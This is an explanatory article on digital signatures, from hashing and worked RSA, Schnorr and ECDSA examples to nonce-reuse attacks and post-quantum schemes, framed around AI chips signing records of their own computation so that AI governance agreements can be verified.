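# Cryptographic signatures for authenticating data, and machines that sign their own outputs

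## What a signature shows, and why AI governance wants machines to sign

A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a piece of data and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the data came from someone who could use the private key, and nobody has altered it since. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced the underlying idea, public-key cryptography, in 1976, and banks, web browsers and software companies now depend on it. AI governance researchers have proposed that each AI chip or server hold its own private key and sign records of what it ran and what it produced, so that a regulator or a rival government could check them.

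Suppose a regulator has approved one language model for answering medical questions. A company sends in a file of answers and says the approved model wrote them. A cheaper model may have written them instead, so the regulator wants evidence of which model did.

The text of an answer shows very little about whether the original model or a compressed copy produced it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) made compressed copies of four open models, which cost less to run, and trained classifiers to tell each copy's answers from the original's. The classifiers were right 48% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy on the easier task of telling different models apart. Asking the model to identify itself did not work either. Other models usually identified themselves as Meta's Llama when a hidden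 instruction told them to, and models correctly answered direct questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

Auditors have better tests available when they can send a service many questions of their own, which the regulator here, with a single file, cannot do. They can compare whole distributions of answers, or the probabilities that the model gave to each word if the provider discloses those. But a provider can use the cheap model for only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the hard case, because it saves money while leaving most responses untouched. Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, so an auditor can mistake an innocent difference for a swap; the paper accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), methods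 that rely only on output behaviour or style often perform poorly against realistic substitution, and outsiders typically see no more than the ordinary user interface. A customer choosing between suppliers may tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation, but that is too high to justify a fine, let alone a charge that one state brings against another.

What would help is a mark on the file that only the approved system could have made.

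### Hashes, keys and a valid signature

Making such a mark usually starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The common hash function SHA-256 gives 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or the hundreds of gigabytes of a large model. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that give the same hash. Such pairs do exist, because there are more possible files than possible hashes. Changing a single comma in the medical file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original.

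Signing also requires a key pair, which is two linked numbers, one private and one public. The owner can publish the public key because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. To sign the file, the owner's computer hashes it and calculates a signature from the hash and the private key. The regulator receives the file and the signature, hashes the file again, and runs a pass-or-fail check using the new hash, the signature and the public key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the everyday example of software updates. A company publishes its public key and signs each update so that users can tell its updates from an impostor's.

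If a signature passes the check, the regulator can conclude that the file came from the holder of the private key and that not a single bit has changed since it was signed. The regulator can also prove both points to others, such as a court or an allied government, because they need only the public key to repeat the check. Cryptographers call this last property non-repudiation. The company cannot plausibly claim that the regulator invented the file, because the regulator never had the private key.

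This assumes that the public key belongs to the company. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a key certificate, which is a statement of who owns the key, signed by a party that both sides trust.

In the literature on verification, the company in this example is the prover, which makes a claim about its computing, and the regulator is the verifier, which checks the claim. States often play both roles at once, as each tries to demonstrate its own compliance while checking the other's. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses these terms to define a cryptographic signature. A prover authenticates a piece of data by encrypting the data, or its hash, with a private key that only the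 prover knows, and verifiers check the result with the public key. The report also covers signatures that machines generate, each machine using its own private key.

The word "encrypting" in that definition fits only RSA, the oldest of the three signature methods in NIST's current standard. Signing with RSA resembles encryption with the keys swapped, while the other two methods don't encrypt anything.

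### Encryption, authentication codes and commitments

With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using the regulator's public key, but only the regulator can decrypt it. This keeps eavesdroppers from reading the message, but it doesn't show who sent it, because anyone could have. A signature shows the reader whose key signed the medical file but doesn't hide its contents, so a company that also wants secrecy has to encrypt the file as well.

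A message authentication code (MAC) comes much closer to a signature. The sender computes a short tag from the data and a secret key, and the recipient checks it by computing the tag again with the same key. Two parties who share the key can be sure that a message came from one of them and arrived unaltered. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the company and the regulator share a key, the regulator could have forged the company's tag, and a court cannot tell which of them made it.

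Arms controllers faced this problem decades before it came up in AI governance. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, May 1990) describes an idea from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In this scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop nuclear tests, and each installs seismometers on the other's soil. The host country fears that the instruments will send out spying data along with the seismic readings, so it wants to read everything they transmit. The country that installed them fears that the host will substitute fake readings for real ones. A MAC cannot satisfy both countries, since a host with the key to check the readings could also forge them. Signatures can. A tamper-proof module inside the seismometer signs each block of data with a private key, and both countries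 check the signature with the public key. The host cannot forge readings because it does not have the private key.

Machines already sign their own readings for governments that distrust each other. Sandia engineers built a signing module for treaty verification systems, described in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, and a later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key methods for treaties with many parties. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban adopted the US signature standard for its stations in 1999. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a 2019 conference poster by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, reports that the software that collects and signs station data runs at more than 100 sites. The stations sign with small hardware tokens, and one supported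 model costs 56 euros. A seismometer has an easier job than an AI chip, though, because it reports one physical quantity and its host has no reason to reprogram it every day.

A commitment fixes data without naming an author. The prover publishes the hash of a private file and later reveals the file. The verifier then hashes the revealed file, and if the prover has swapped it, the two hashes differ. Harack and colleagues suggest using commitments as model fingerprints, so that a developer can commit to a particular model without disclosing any of it. A hash conceals only what nobody can guess. If the file contains just "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so careful schemes mix in a long random number. Anyone can also copy a bare hash and post it as their own, so a prover who wants the commitment to count as theirs signs it.

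Commitments also let a verifier learn a lot from a small disclosure. Say a company has committed separately to 100,000 records, of which 1% are false. If the verifier picks 300 at random and the company must open them, the chance of hitting at least one false record is about 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, and the other 99.7% of the records stay private. (The verifier does have to be able to recognise a false record on seeing it, and with AI workloads that can be the difficult part.)

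### Why the machine should hold the key

If the company signs the medical file with its own key, the regulator learns that the company stands behind the file, which matters in court. But the signature is weak evidence of which model ran, because a company can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Under the proposal for machine signatures, the chip that runs the model also produces a record and signs it, ideally with a private key that the owner cannot read or use at will. The cryptography does not have to change for this. Under NIST's standard, the "entity" that signs may be a person, an organisation, a device or a process.

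Governance creates a demand for signing machines because governments might want rules on AI whose compliance they can check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule requiring developers to test, before deploying a new model widely, how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state may refuse to hold back its own AI programme under such a rule if it cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back theirs. Whatever the exact rule, they argue, much of the checking consists of identifying which models, data and code a prover actually used. A signed record from the hardware directly meets that need.

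Human inspectors cannot supply the same answer. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could confirm what hardware a data centre contains, but there are already millions of AI chips, and they judge it infeasible to inspect all of them fully and frequently. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a chip what it computed earlier. A verifier can easily check millions of signatures, and a chip can sign the hash of a model so that the verifier never sees the model.

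None of this makes the hardware trustworthy. Baker and colleagues list security features inside chips as one of six possible layers of verification. They say this layer might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it has unsolved technical problems, and a rival state may not trust its suppliers. Harack and colleagues note serious open questions about how secure the keys inside today's chips are, including Nvidia's.

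### Authentic and true

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, November 15, 2000*, objects to the textbook statement that the signer computes the signature: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." The mathematics proves that the private key was in a computer when that computer calculated the signature, but not that the key's owner agreed to the document or ever saw it, since a rogue program can display one text and sign another. Schneier's remedy is a trusted signing computer, but security then depends on that computer's hardware and software rather than on the mathematics.

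Part of the complaint no longer applies when a machine signs, because nobody needs to know what a chip intended. Schneier accepts that authenticating the computer alone is sometimes good enough. But the signature still depends on hardware and software, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty with machine signatures.

A valid signature is evidence that data are authentic, meaning that they come from their claimed source and nobody has changed them. It doesn't show that the data are true. If the host of a seismometer manages to cushion it from the ground, the instrument will still sign authentic readings, but they won't capture the ground's movement. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) explicitly assumes that the monitoring system itself is sound and that cheats can only forge, alter or resend the data it produces. Under that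 assumption, the paper shows how two parties who each presume the other deceitful, as well as outside arbiters, can all trust the data.

That assumption matters more with AI. Suppose a server signs a record naming the approved model as the author of the medical file. If the server's software took the model's name from a label the company typed in, the record is authentic but may well be false. Attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about the software it has loaded, is an attempt to reduce this risk.

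A signature also does not show that the key has stayed inside the machine. Someone who has copied the key can use it on any computer to make signatures that pass the same check and contain no trace of the copying. Guarding against stolen keys therefore requires protections beyond the signature.

Signatures also cannot reveal activity that the machine never recorded. A company could run the approved model, sign those records faithfully, and run something forbidden on the same chips without producing any record. The monitoring devices that Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes put a running counter in every signed message, so a missing message leaves a gap in the numbers, but activity that never entered the series leaves no gap. Harack and colleagues note more generally that a state can demonstrate that something exists by showing it, while evidence that something does not exist is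 far harder to produce. Baker and colleagues split verification into two jobs, confirming that declared computing was what the prover claims and confirming that there was no undeclared computing. Signatures contribute mainly to the first.

Signed records can help a verifier check for undeclared computing because computing power is finite. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If signed and verified records account for 6.9 million of them, undeclared work can have used at most the remaining 300,000, which also include idle time. This calculation covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. A state that secretly makes or buys other chips can train a forbidden model on them without falsifying any signed record.

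## How signing and verifying work

A signature scheme consists of three procedures: key generation, signing and verification. Key generation takes a security level and some random bits, and produces a private key and a matching public key. Signing turns a message and the private key into a signature. Verification takes the message, the signature and the public key, and returns whether the signature is valid. These definitions follow *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988), which notes that key generation must use randomness because its output includes a secret that an adversary must not be able to predict. Signing may also use randomness, in which case one message can have many valid signatures.

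Digital signatures are difficult to design mainly because people can copy digital data perfectly, as Diffie and Hellman pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). If a company attached the same secret code to every file it approved, the first recipient could paste that code onto any other file. So the signature has to depend on the message as well as the signer.

### Why the signer signs a hash

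A large file is hashed before signing, which leaves one short number to sign, because the arithmetic of signing works on numbers of limited size. With a 2,048-bit RSA key, each number can be at most 256 bytes long. Without hashing, a company would have to cut a 140-gigabyte model into about 550 million pieces and sign each one. The signatures would take up as much space as the model, and an attacker could still drop some pieces or change their order.

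The idea of shrinking a message before signing it is as old as digital signatures. Diffie and Hellman describe a scheme by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in which the signer reveals one secret string of about 100 bits for every bit of the message, so a million-bit message would need a signature of about 100 million bits. If the signer first shrinks the message to 50 bits, the signature shrinks to about 5,000 bits.

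A signature on a file's hash is valid for every file with the same hash. If a company could make a harmless model and a forbidden one with the same hash, a machine's signature on the harmless model would also be valid for the forbidden one. A 50-bit hash would be far too short to prevent this today, because someone who hashes about 2^25 (34 million) files has a fair chance of finding two that match. With a 256-bit hash, they would need to hash about 2^128 files, which is infeasible.

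Hashing also lets designers split the work between components. In many existing systems, the component that holds the private key receives only the hash, which is computed elsewhere (Pornin, 2013, *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*). A small security chip can therefore sign an enormous model without reading it. But the chip can't tell what the hash represents, so anyone relying on the signature must also trust the software that supplied the hash.

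### What counts as a secure signature

The claim that nobody can forge a signature is vague unless we specify what the forger has to work with and what counts as success. Goldwasser and colleagues complained that people had been calling schemes secure without specifying the attack, and they ranked both the kinds of attack and the degrees of success. The weakest forger knows only the public key. A stronger one has also seen some signed messages. The strongest, who carries out an adaptive chosen-message attack, can ask the signer to sign messages of the forger's choice and can pick each one after studying the earlier signatures.

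A forger can also succeed to different degrees. The greatest success is recovering the private key. Next is finding another way to sign any message, then signing one particular message fixed in advance. The least is producing a valid signature on some new message, even gibberish.

The standard definition of security assumes the strongest kind of attack and counts even the smallest success as a break. The forger has the public key and can request signatures on as many chosen messages as time allows. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no forger with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

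Letting the forger choose the messages is realistic, because some signers have little control over what they sign. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less whatever documents people bring. An AI server that signs records of its work is in much the same position. Its owner decides which jobs it runs, and so largely decides what it signs. The owner also has the strongest motive to forge a record.

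A forger who can choose which messages get signed can sometimes discover the secret key. In a scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979, the signature on a number is its square root modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. ("Modulo n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts.) Suppose n = 33. The forger picks 4, squares it, and asks for a signature on 16. Modulo 33, the number 16 has four square roots, which are 4, 7, 26 and 29, and the signer cannot tell which one the forger started from. If the signer returns 7, the forger adds 4 and 7 to get 11, which is one of the secret primes, and can now sign anything. If the signer returns 26, the forger adds 4 and 26 to get 30, which shares the other secret prime, 3, with 33. Each request therefore has a one in two chance of revealing the key.

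Rabin's scheme came with a proof that forging a signature on a chosen message was as hard as factoring n, as long as the forger could not choose what the signer signed. Such proofs show how to turn any successful forger into a program that factors n. An attacker who can choose what gets signed could therefore use the honest signer in place of the forger and factor n. Cryptographers suspected that any scheme with such a proof would have this weakness, but Goldwasser and colleagues designed one that does not. Their scheme signs a fresh random value, then uses that value to sign the message. Its guarantee still depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved.

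The definition of forgery does not cover copying. If a company resubmits last month's signed record, the signature will still pass the check. Verifiers guard against this by requiring the signed data to include a fresh value, such as a random challenge or a counter.

### RSA with small numbers

Diffie and Hellman had no practical signature scheme. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published the first one in 1978, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, and it is called RSA after their initials. With tiny numbers, a person can do the whole calculation by hand.

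To generate keys, the signer picks two primes, here 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. The signer also needs two exponents, e and d, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The pair e = 3 and d = 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21. The public key is n = 33 with e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. The primes must also stay secret, because anyone who knows them can calculate d from e.

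If the file's hash is 5, the signature is 5^7 mod 33. This equals 14, the remainder when 5^7 = 78,125 is divided by 33.

The verifier hashes the file, gets 5, and then raises the signature to the public exponent. The result is 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody had altered the file so that its hash became 6, the signature would still give 5 and the check would fail.

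The check works because raising a number to the power 7 and then to the power 3 is the same as raising it to the power 21. Modulo 33, powers repeat every 20 steps, so 5^21 equals 5^1, which is 5.

The 33 in the example is easy to factor, so an n used in practice must be much larger. Rivest and colleagues recommended 200 digits. Cook (2024) notes that the 2023 revision of the US standard raised the minimum from 1,024 bits to 2,048, which is about 617 digits. Computers handle such large numbers by squaring repeatedly and taking the remainder at each step. In the example, 5^2 is 25, and 5^4 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. So 5^7 can be computed as 31 × 25 × 5, which leaves 14, without working out 78,125. For a 2,048-bit exponent, this method takes about 4,100 multiplications at most.

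### Padding, and the phrase "encrypting with the private key"

Cryptographers call this version textbook RSA, and its signatures are easy to forge. A forger can choose a signature first and then compute the number it signs. Cubing 4 gives 64, which leaves 31, so 4 is a valid signature on 31, made without the private key. A forger can also multiply two existing signatures. The signature on 5 is 14 and the signature on 3 is 9. Their product is 126, which leaves 27, a valid signature on 5 × 3 = 15. Goldwasser and colleagues list both weaknesses.

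Hashing blocks the simplest versions of these attacks, because the forger would need a file whose hash is 31 or 15, and with a real hash function nobody can find one. But signing a bare hash is still unsafe. A 256-bit hash is much smaller than a 2,048-bit n, and some hashes are products of small primes. A forger who collects signatures on enough files with such hashes can work out the signature on each small prime, then multiply those signatures into one for a new file. This takes far less work than factoring n.

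Real RSA therefore pads the hash to the full length of n in a prescribed format. *PKCS #1* (Jonsson and Rusch, 2016) sets out two formats. With a 2,048-bit key and SHA-256, the older format gives a 256-byte number that contains 202 identical filler bytes, followed by a label for the hash function and the 32-byte hash. If a forger multiplies signatures together or cubes a random number, the result has practically no chance of fitting that pattern, and the verifier rejects it. The newer format, PSS, also mixes in random data.

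Many explanations, including the definition from Harack and colleagues, call signing "encrypting" with the private key. The idea comes from the early papers, which described signing as decryption instead. Diffie and Hellman had the signer "decipher" the message with the secret key, and Rivest and colleagues defined the signature as the result of applying the decryption procedure to an unencrypted message. Both descriptions are accurate enough for textbook RSA, because encrypting, decrypting, signing and verifying all raise a number to a power modulo n, and the two exponents cancel each other in either order.

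Describing an RSA signature as a hash "encrypted with the private key" is misleading once padding is involved. Encryption needs padding that contains random data, because otherwise an eavesdropper could guess the message, encrypt the guess and compare the results. Signing needs padding with a structure that the verifier can check. A programmer who took the description literally and called an encryption function with the private key would get the wrong kind of padding. In the other signature methods in common use, the verifier doesn't recover a hash from the signature.

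### Schnorr signatures

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) describes a method designed to run quickly on the weak processors in smart cards. It relies on a different hard problem, called the discrete logarithm problem. With the prime p = 23 and the number g = 2, for example, calculating 2^7 mod 23 is easy and gives 13. The discrete logarithm problem is finding the exponent 7 from 13, and for large, well-chosen numbers nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary computer. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, because 2^11 = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, so calculations with exponents can use remainders modulo q = 11. All signers can share p, q and g.

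| Step | Formula | With small numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a private key | x, at random | 7 |
| Calculate the public key | y = g^x mod p | 2^7 mod 23 = 13 |
| Choose a secret for this signature only | k, at random | 5 |
| Calculate r | r = g^k mod p | 2^5 mod 23 = 9 |
| Hash r together with the message | e | 3 |
| Calculate s | s = k + ex mod q | 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 |
| Verify | g^s = r × y^e mod p | 2^4 = 16, and 9 × 13^3 also leaves 16 |

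The two sides of the check agree because g^s is g^(k + ex), which is g^k times (g^x)^e, or r × y^e. The verifier needs only public values and never learns x or k. (Schnorr's own public key is the inverse of this y, so in the paper y^e appears on the other side of the equation.)

The signer hashes r along with the message so that a forger cannot choose r to fit a known e. The scheme began as a live test of identity, in which the prover sends r, the verifier replies with a random e, and the prover answers with s. Someone without the private key can pass only by guessing e before sending r. A cheat who guesses 3 can pick s = 2 and work backwards to r = 8, which passes the check because 2^2 = 4 and 8 × 13^3 also leaves 4. The trick fails if the verifier sends any other e. When a machine signs a file, no verifier is there to pick e, so the hash supplies it. The signer has to settle on r before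 calculating e, and any change to r or the message gives a new, unpredictable e.

The smart card can calculate r while it is idle. Once the message arrives, the card hashes it. With the key sizes Schnorr proposed, the main work left is then to multiply a 140-bit number by a 72-bit number. Signatures at those sizes were 212 bits long, less than half the length of RSA signatures at the time.

### ECDSA and Ed25519

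The current standard from NIST (2023) specifies RSA and two other methods, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) and the Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA). Both work much like Schnorr's method, but use points on a curve instead of powers modulo p. Any two points can be added by a fixed rule to get a third. Adding a fixed starting point to itself x times is easy even for an enormous x, but recovering x from the result is infeasible on ordinary computers.

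Elliptic curves allow much shorter keys and signatures than RSA. Ed25519, the most widely implemented form of EdDSA, has 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures, while a signature from a 2,048-bit RSA key takes 256 bytes. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) estimates that breaking an Ed25519 key would take about 2^128 steps. A large enough quantum computer, however, would break Ed25519, RSA and ECDSA.

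Ed25519 is a variant of Schnorr's scheme. The signature consists of a point R and a number S, and the verifier checks that S·B = R + h·A. Here B is the starting point, A is the public key, and h is a hash of R, A and the message. This is the equation g^s = r × y^e again, with addition in place of multiplication. (The full specification also multiplies both sides by 8, for technical reasons to do with the curve.)

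Plain Ed25519 takes the whole message as input rather than a hash of it, and the signer has to read the message twice. This keeps the scheme secure even if someone learns to find pairs of files with the same hash. For a model of hundreds of gigabytes, two passes inside the signing component would be a heavy burden, so a machine would more likely hash the model elsewhere and sign the hash, which gives up that protection.

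ECDSA combines the same ingredients differently. The signer picks a secret k, adds together k copies of the starting point G, and takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point. The second half of the signature is s = (h + xr)/k mod q, where h is the hash of the message and x is the private key. (Dividing by k modulo q means multiplying by the number whose product with k is 1 modulo q.) The verifier calculates (h/s)·G + (r/s)·U, where U is the public key, and checks that the horizontal coordinate of that point gives r. A correctly made signature passes because the formula for s rearranges to k = (h + xr)/s, so the verifier computes the signer's point without knowing k.

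### Why the per-signature secret must never repeat

In Schnorr's scheme, everyone can see s and e, but the equation s = k + ex still has two unknowns, x and k. As long as k is random and used only once, s reveals nothing about x.

Suppose the signer in the table uses k = 5 again for a second message, whose hash e is 8. The new s is 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which leaves 6 when divided by 11. An observer now has two equations modulo 11, 4 = k + 3x and 6 = k + 8x. Subtracting the first from the second removes k and leaves 2 = 5x. Dividing by 5 modulo 11 means multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves 1 when divided by 11. The private key x is therefore 2 × 9 = 18, which reduces to 7.

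Anyone can do this without breaking into the machine, by searching published signatures for a repeated r, because the same k always gives the same r. ECDSA has the same weakness. Two signatures with the same r give k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and then x = (s₁k − h₁)/r. An AI chip that signed thousands of records a day for a rival government would give that government many signatures to search, and a single repeat would let it sign records in the chip's name.

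Schnorr proves that anyone who can answer two different values of e for the same r can calculate the private key. The proof is meant to show that the identity test is secure, since a cheat who could pass it much more often than by lucky guessing could also work out the key. But if an honest signer uses the same k for two different messages, the two signatures contain such a pair of answers, and anyone who sees them can calculate the signer's private key.

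Pornin warns that slight biases in how a machine picks k can be enough for an attack, even if k never repeats. PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, had such a bias for years. According to PuTTY's *Switch to RFC 6979 for DSA nonce generation*, its developer did not trust Windows to supply good random numbers and, with help from security researchers at Cambridge, devised a way to generate k without them. This method computed k from a 512-bit hash. On one of the curves that PuTTY supported, k should range over 521-bit numbers, so the top nine bits were always zero. Each signature leaked a little information about the private key, and a few dozen signatures were enough to recover the key.

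### Signing without fresh randomness

PuTTY's developer had good reason to worry about randomness, because computers follow instructions and have to collect unpredictability from outside, for instance from electrical noise or the timing of events. Small devices have few such sources. Pornin reports that designers of smart cards and similar systems often preferred RSA with the older padding, despite its extra computation, because it needs no random numbers when signing. If a server operator starts two virtual machines from the same saved state, both may draw the same "random" k. Automatic tests cannot reliably tell a good source of randomness from a bad one, so developers often discover a bad one only after somebody has exploited it.

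The remedy is to calculate k from the private key and the message. Pornin's internet specification, RFC 6979, does this for ECDSA. The signer feeds the private key and the hash of the message into HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, and uses the output as k. The result looks random to anyone without the private key, and different messages give unrelated values of k. If the machine signs the same message twice, k repeats, but the second signature is identical to the first and reveals nothing new. Verifiers do not need to change their software or know how the signer chose k.

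The details still matter, as PuTTY's developers found, and PuTTY has since switched to RFC 6979. When HMAC produces a number that is too large, a signer following the RFC discards it and calculates another. Taking the remainder would be simpler but would introduce a bias. With q = 11 and four-bit numbers from 0 to 15, for example, each of the values 0 to 4 would be twice as likely as each of the values 5 to 10.

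Ed25519 has used deterministic signing from the start. The signer hashes the private key, uses one half of the result as the secret number in the signing equation, and hashes the other half together with the message to get the per-signature secret. Deterministic signing is easier to test because a correct implementation must reproduce published examples bit for bit.

Generating the private key still takes real randomness. Pornin suggests that a device could generate its key in the factory, under controlled conditions, and sign deterministically from then on. That would suit an AI chip, as long as the verifier trusts the factory.

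Deterministic signing also has a drawback when the attacker has physical access to the machine, as the owner of an AI server does. Signing one message repeatedly repeats the same calculation, so an attacker who measures the chip's power use can average out the noise. The attacker could also disturb a run, for example with a brief drop in voltage, so that the machine calculates a wrong value of e. This run and a normal one then share k but differ in e, and if the attacker can work out the wrong value, the subtraction above gives the private key.

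A variant in Pornin's document makes both attacks harder. The signer adds a counter or a clock reading to the private key and the hash when calculating k, so that k changes even when it signs the same message again. This looks like the better choice for a machine held by a party with a motive to cheat. If the owner resets the counter, the machine reverts to ordinary deterministic signing, which still gives different messages different values of k.

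## Choosing an algorithm that outlasts the hardware

Websites that renew their key certificates every few weeks can switch to a new signature algorithm just as quickly. Techzine's *Let's Encrypt drastically shortens certificate lifespans* reports that Let's Encrypt, which issues these certificates, is cutting their lifetime from 90 days to 45. From March 2029, industry rules will limit lifetimes to 47 days.

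An AI chip is much harder to change. When it starts up, a small program built permanently into the silicon checks the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it, is also in permanent memory. Manufacturers make these parts permanent because an attacker who could replace the key could load firmware that signs false records, but this also means nobody can replace them when the algorithm becomes weak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that buyers who ignore this limitation may later have to replace the hardware, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

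A firmware update cannot fix the problem once the signature algorithm has failed. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature to decide whether to accept an update, so anyone who can forge that signature can supply updates too.

Signed records also have to remain convincing for much longer than the signature used in a web connection. A browser checks a site's signature while connecting, so someone who breaks the key ten years later gains nothing from that old connection. But suppose two states argue in 2037 about whether a training run in 2027 broke their agreement. If anyone can calculate the chip's private key from its public key by then, either state can forge a record dated 2027 that passes the check, and a state confronted with a genuine record can claim it is fake.

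### What a quantum computer would break

Quantum computers need far fewer steps than ordinary ones for a few kinds of problem. One is finding how many steps the powers of a number take to repeat modulo n, which Peter Shor showed in 1994 is enough to break RSA. In the earlier example, n = 33. The powers of 5 modulo 33 first return to 1 at 5^10, so 33 divides 5^10 − 1, which equals (5^5 − 1) × (5^5 + 1). Since 5^5 is 23 modulo 33, the two brackets become 22 and 24. The first shares the prime 11 with 33, and the second shares the prime 3. These are the two secret primes, and an attacker can use them to compute the private key.

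A close relative of this method finds discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves, so ECDSA and Ed25519 would fail as well. Longer keys would help little, because the quantum computer's work grows only modestly with key length. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, note that engineers keep getting closer to a large enough machine, though nobody is known to have built one. Recent research has cut the estimated cost of building one, according to *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, an article on a June 2026 executive order. The order requires the most important US federal systems to adopt quantum-safe signatures by the end of 2031, when AI chips installed in 2026 could still be running.

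Quantum computers weaken hash functions much less. The best known quantum search would take about 2^128 steps to find an input with a given 256-bit hash, compared with about 2^256 for a classical search, and neither is feasible.

### Lamport's one-time signature

A hash function alone is enough to build a signature scheme. The simplest such scheme is Leslie Lamport's, which Diffie and Hellman described in 1976. With SHA-256, it works as follows.

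1. The signer generates 512 random secret strings of 32 bytes each, in 256 pairs. Each pair corresponds to one bit of a hash, with one string for the value 0 and the other for the value 1. These strings are the private key.
2. The signer hashes every string and publishes the 512 results, in order, as the public key.
3. To sign a file, the signer hashes it and goes through the 256 bits of the result. For each bit, the signer reveals the string that matches its value. The 256 revealed strings are the signature.
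4. The verifier hashes the file, hashes each revealed string, and checks that the results match the right entries in the public key.

A forger who wants to sign a different file needs strings that the signer has not revealed, and would have to work backwards from their hashes to get them.

Each key can safely sign only once. Two files' hashes differ in about half of their 256 bits, so after a second signature a forger has both strings for about 128 positions. After four signatures, only about 32 positions still restrict the forger. About one file in 2^32, or 4 billion, has a hash that matches at those positions, and a graphics card can try that many variations of a file in seconds.

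Ralph Merkle found a way to sign many files under one short public key. The signer makes many one-time keys, hashes their public keys together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. The root is the public key for the whole set. Each signature includes the neighbouring hashes that a verifier needs to recompute the root. The signer has to keep track of which keys it has used. A manufacturer that signs firmware a few times a year can manage that, but a server restored to an earlier state might use a key twice.

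SLH-DSA, the Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Algorithm, doesn't require the signer to count used keys. Its tree has at least 2^63 keys at the bottom, which the signer derives from a short secret when needed. The signer picks a key by hashing the message with some other data. Two signatures rarely use the same key, and these keys stay secure if reused a few times.

### Lattices, and the price in bytes

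ML-DSA, the Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm, relies on equations with errors in them. Anyone can solve two equations such as 3a + 5b = 14 and 2a + b = 7 with school algebra. But if there are hundreds of unknowns and each equation contains a small secret error, the errors grow during the algebra until they hide the answer. The public key in ML-DSA is a set of such equations, and the private key contains the small numbers that solve them.

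Signing follows much the same steps as Schnorr's method, but with long lists of numbers instead of single numbers. If a signature would leak information about the private key, the signer discards it and tries again with a fresh secret.

Solving the equations amounts to finding an unusually short step between points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that this is hard, even for ordinary computers. ML-DSA also keeps its keys short by building a repeating pattern into its equations. This makes the lattice "structured", and an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern. SLH-DSA needs only a sound hash function. A machine that signs hashes of models already depends on one, so SLH-DSA adds very little mathematical risk. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that NIST standardised both in August 2024,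 with ML-DSA as the primary standard and SLH-DSA as a backup based on different mathematics.

The sizes below are in bytes and follow NIST's standards FIPS 186-5, 204 and 205. Higher numbers in the names mean higher security. In SLH-DSA names, "s" means small signatures and "f" means fast signing.

| Scheme | Private key | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,560 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
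| ML-DSA-65 | 4,032 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,896 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 64 | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 64 | 32 | 17,088 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 128 | 64 | 29,792 |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 128 | 64 | 49,856 |

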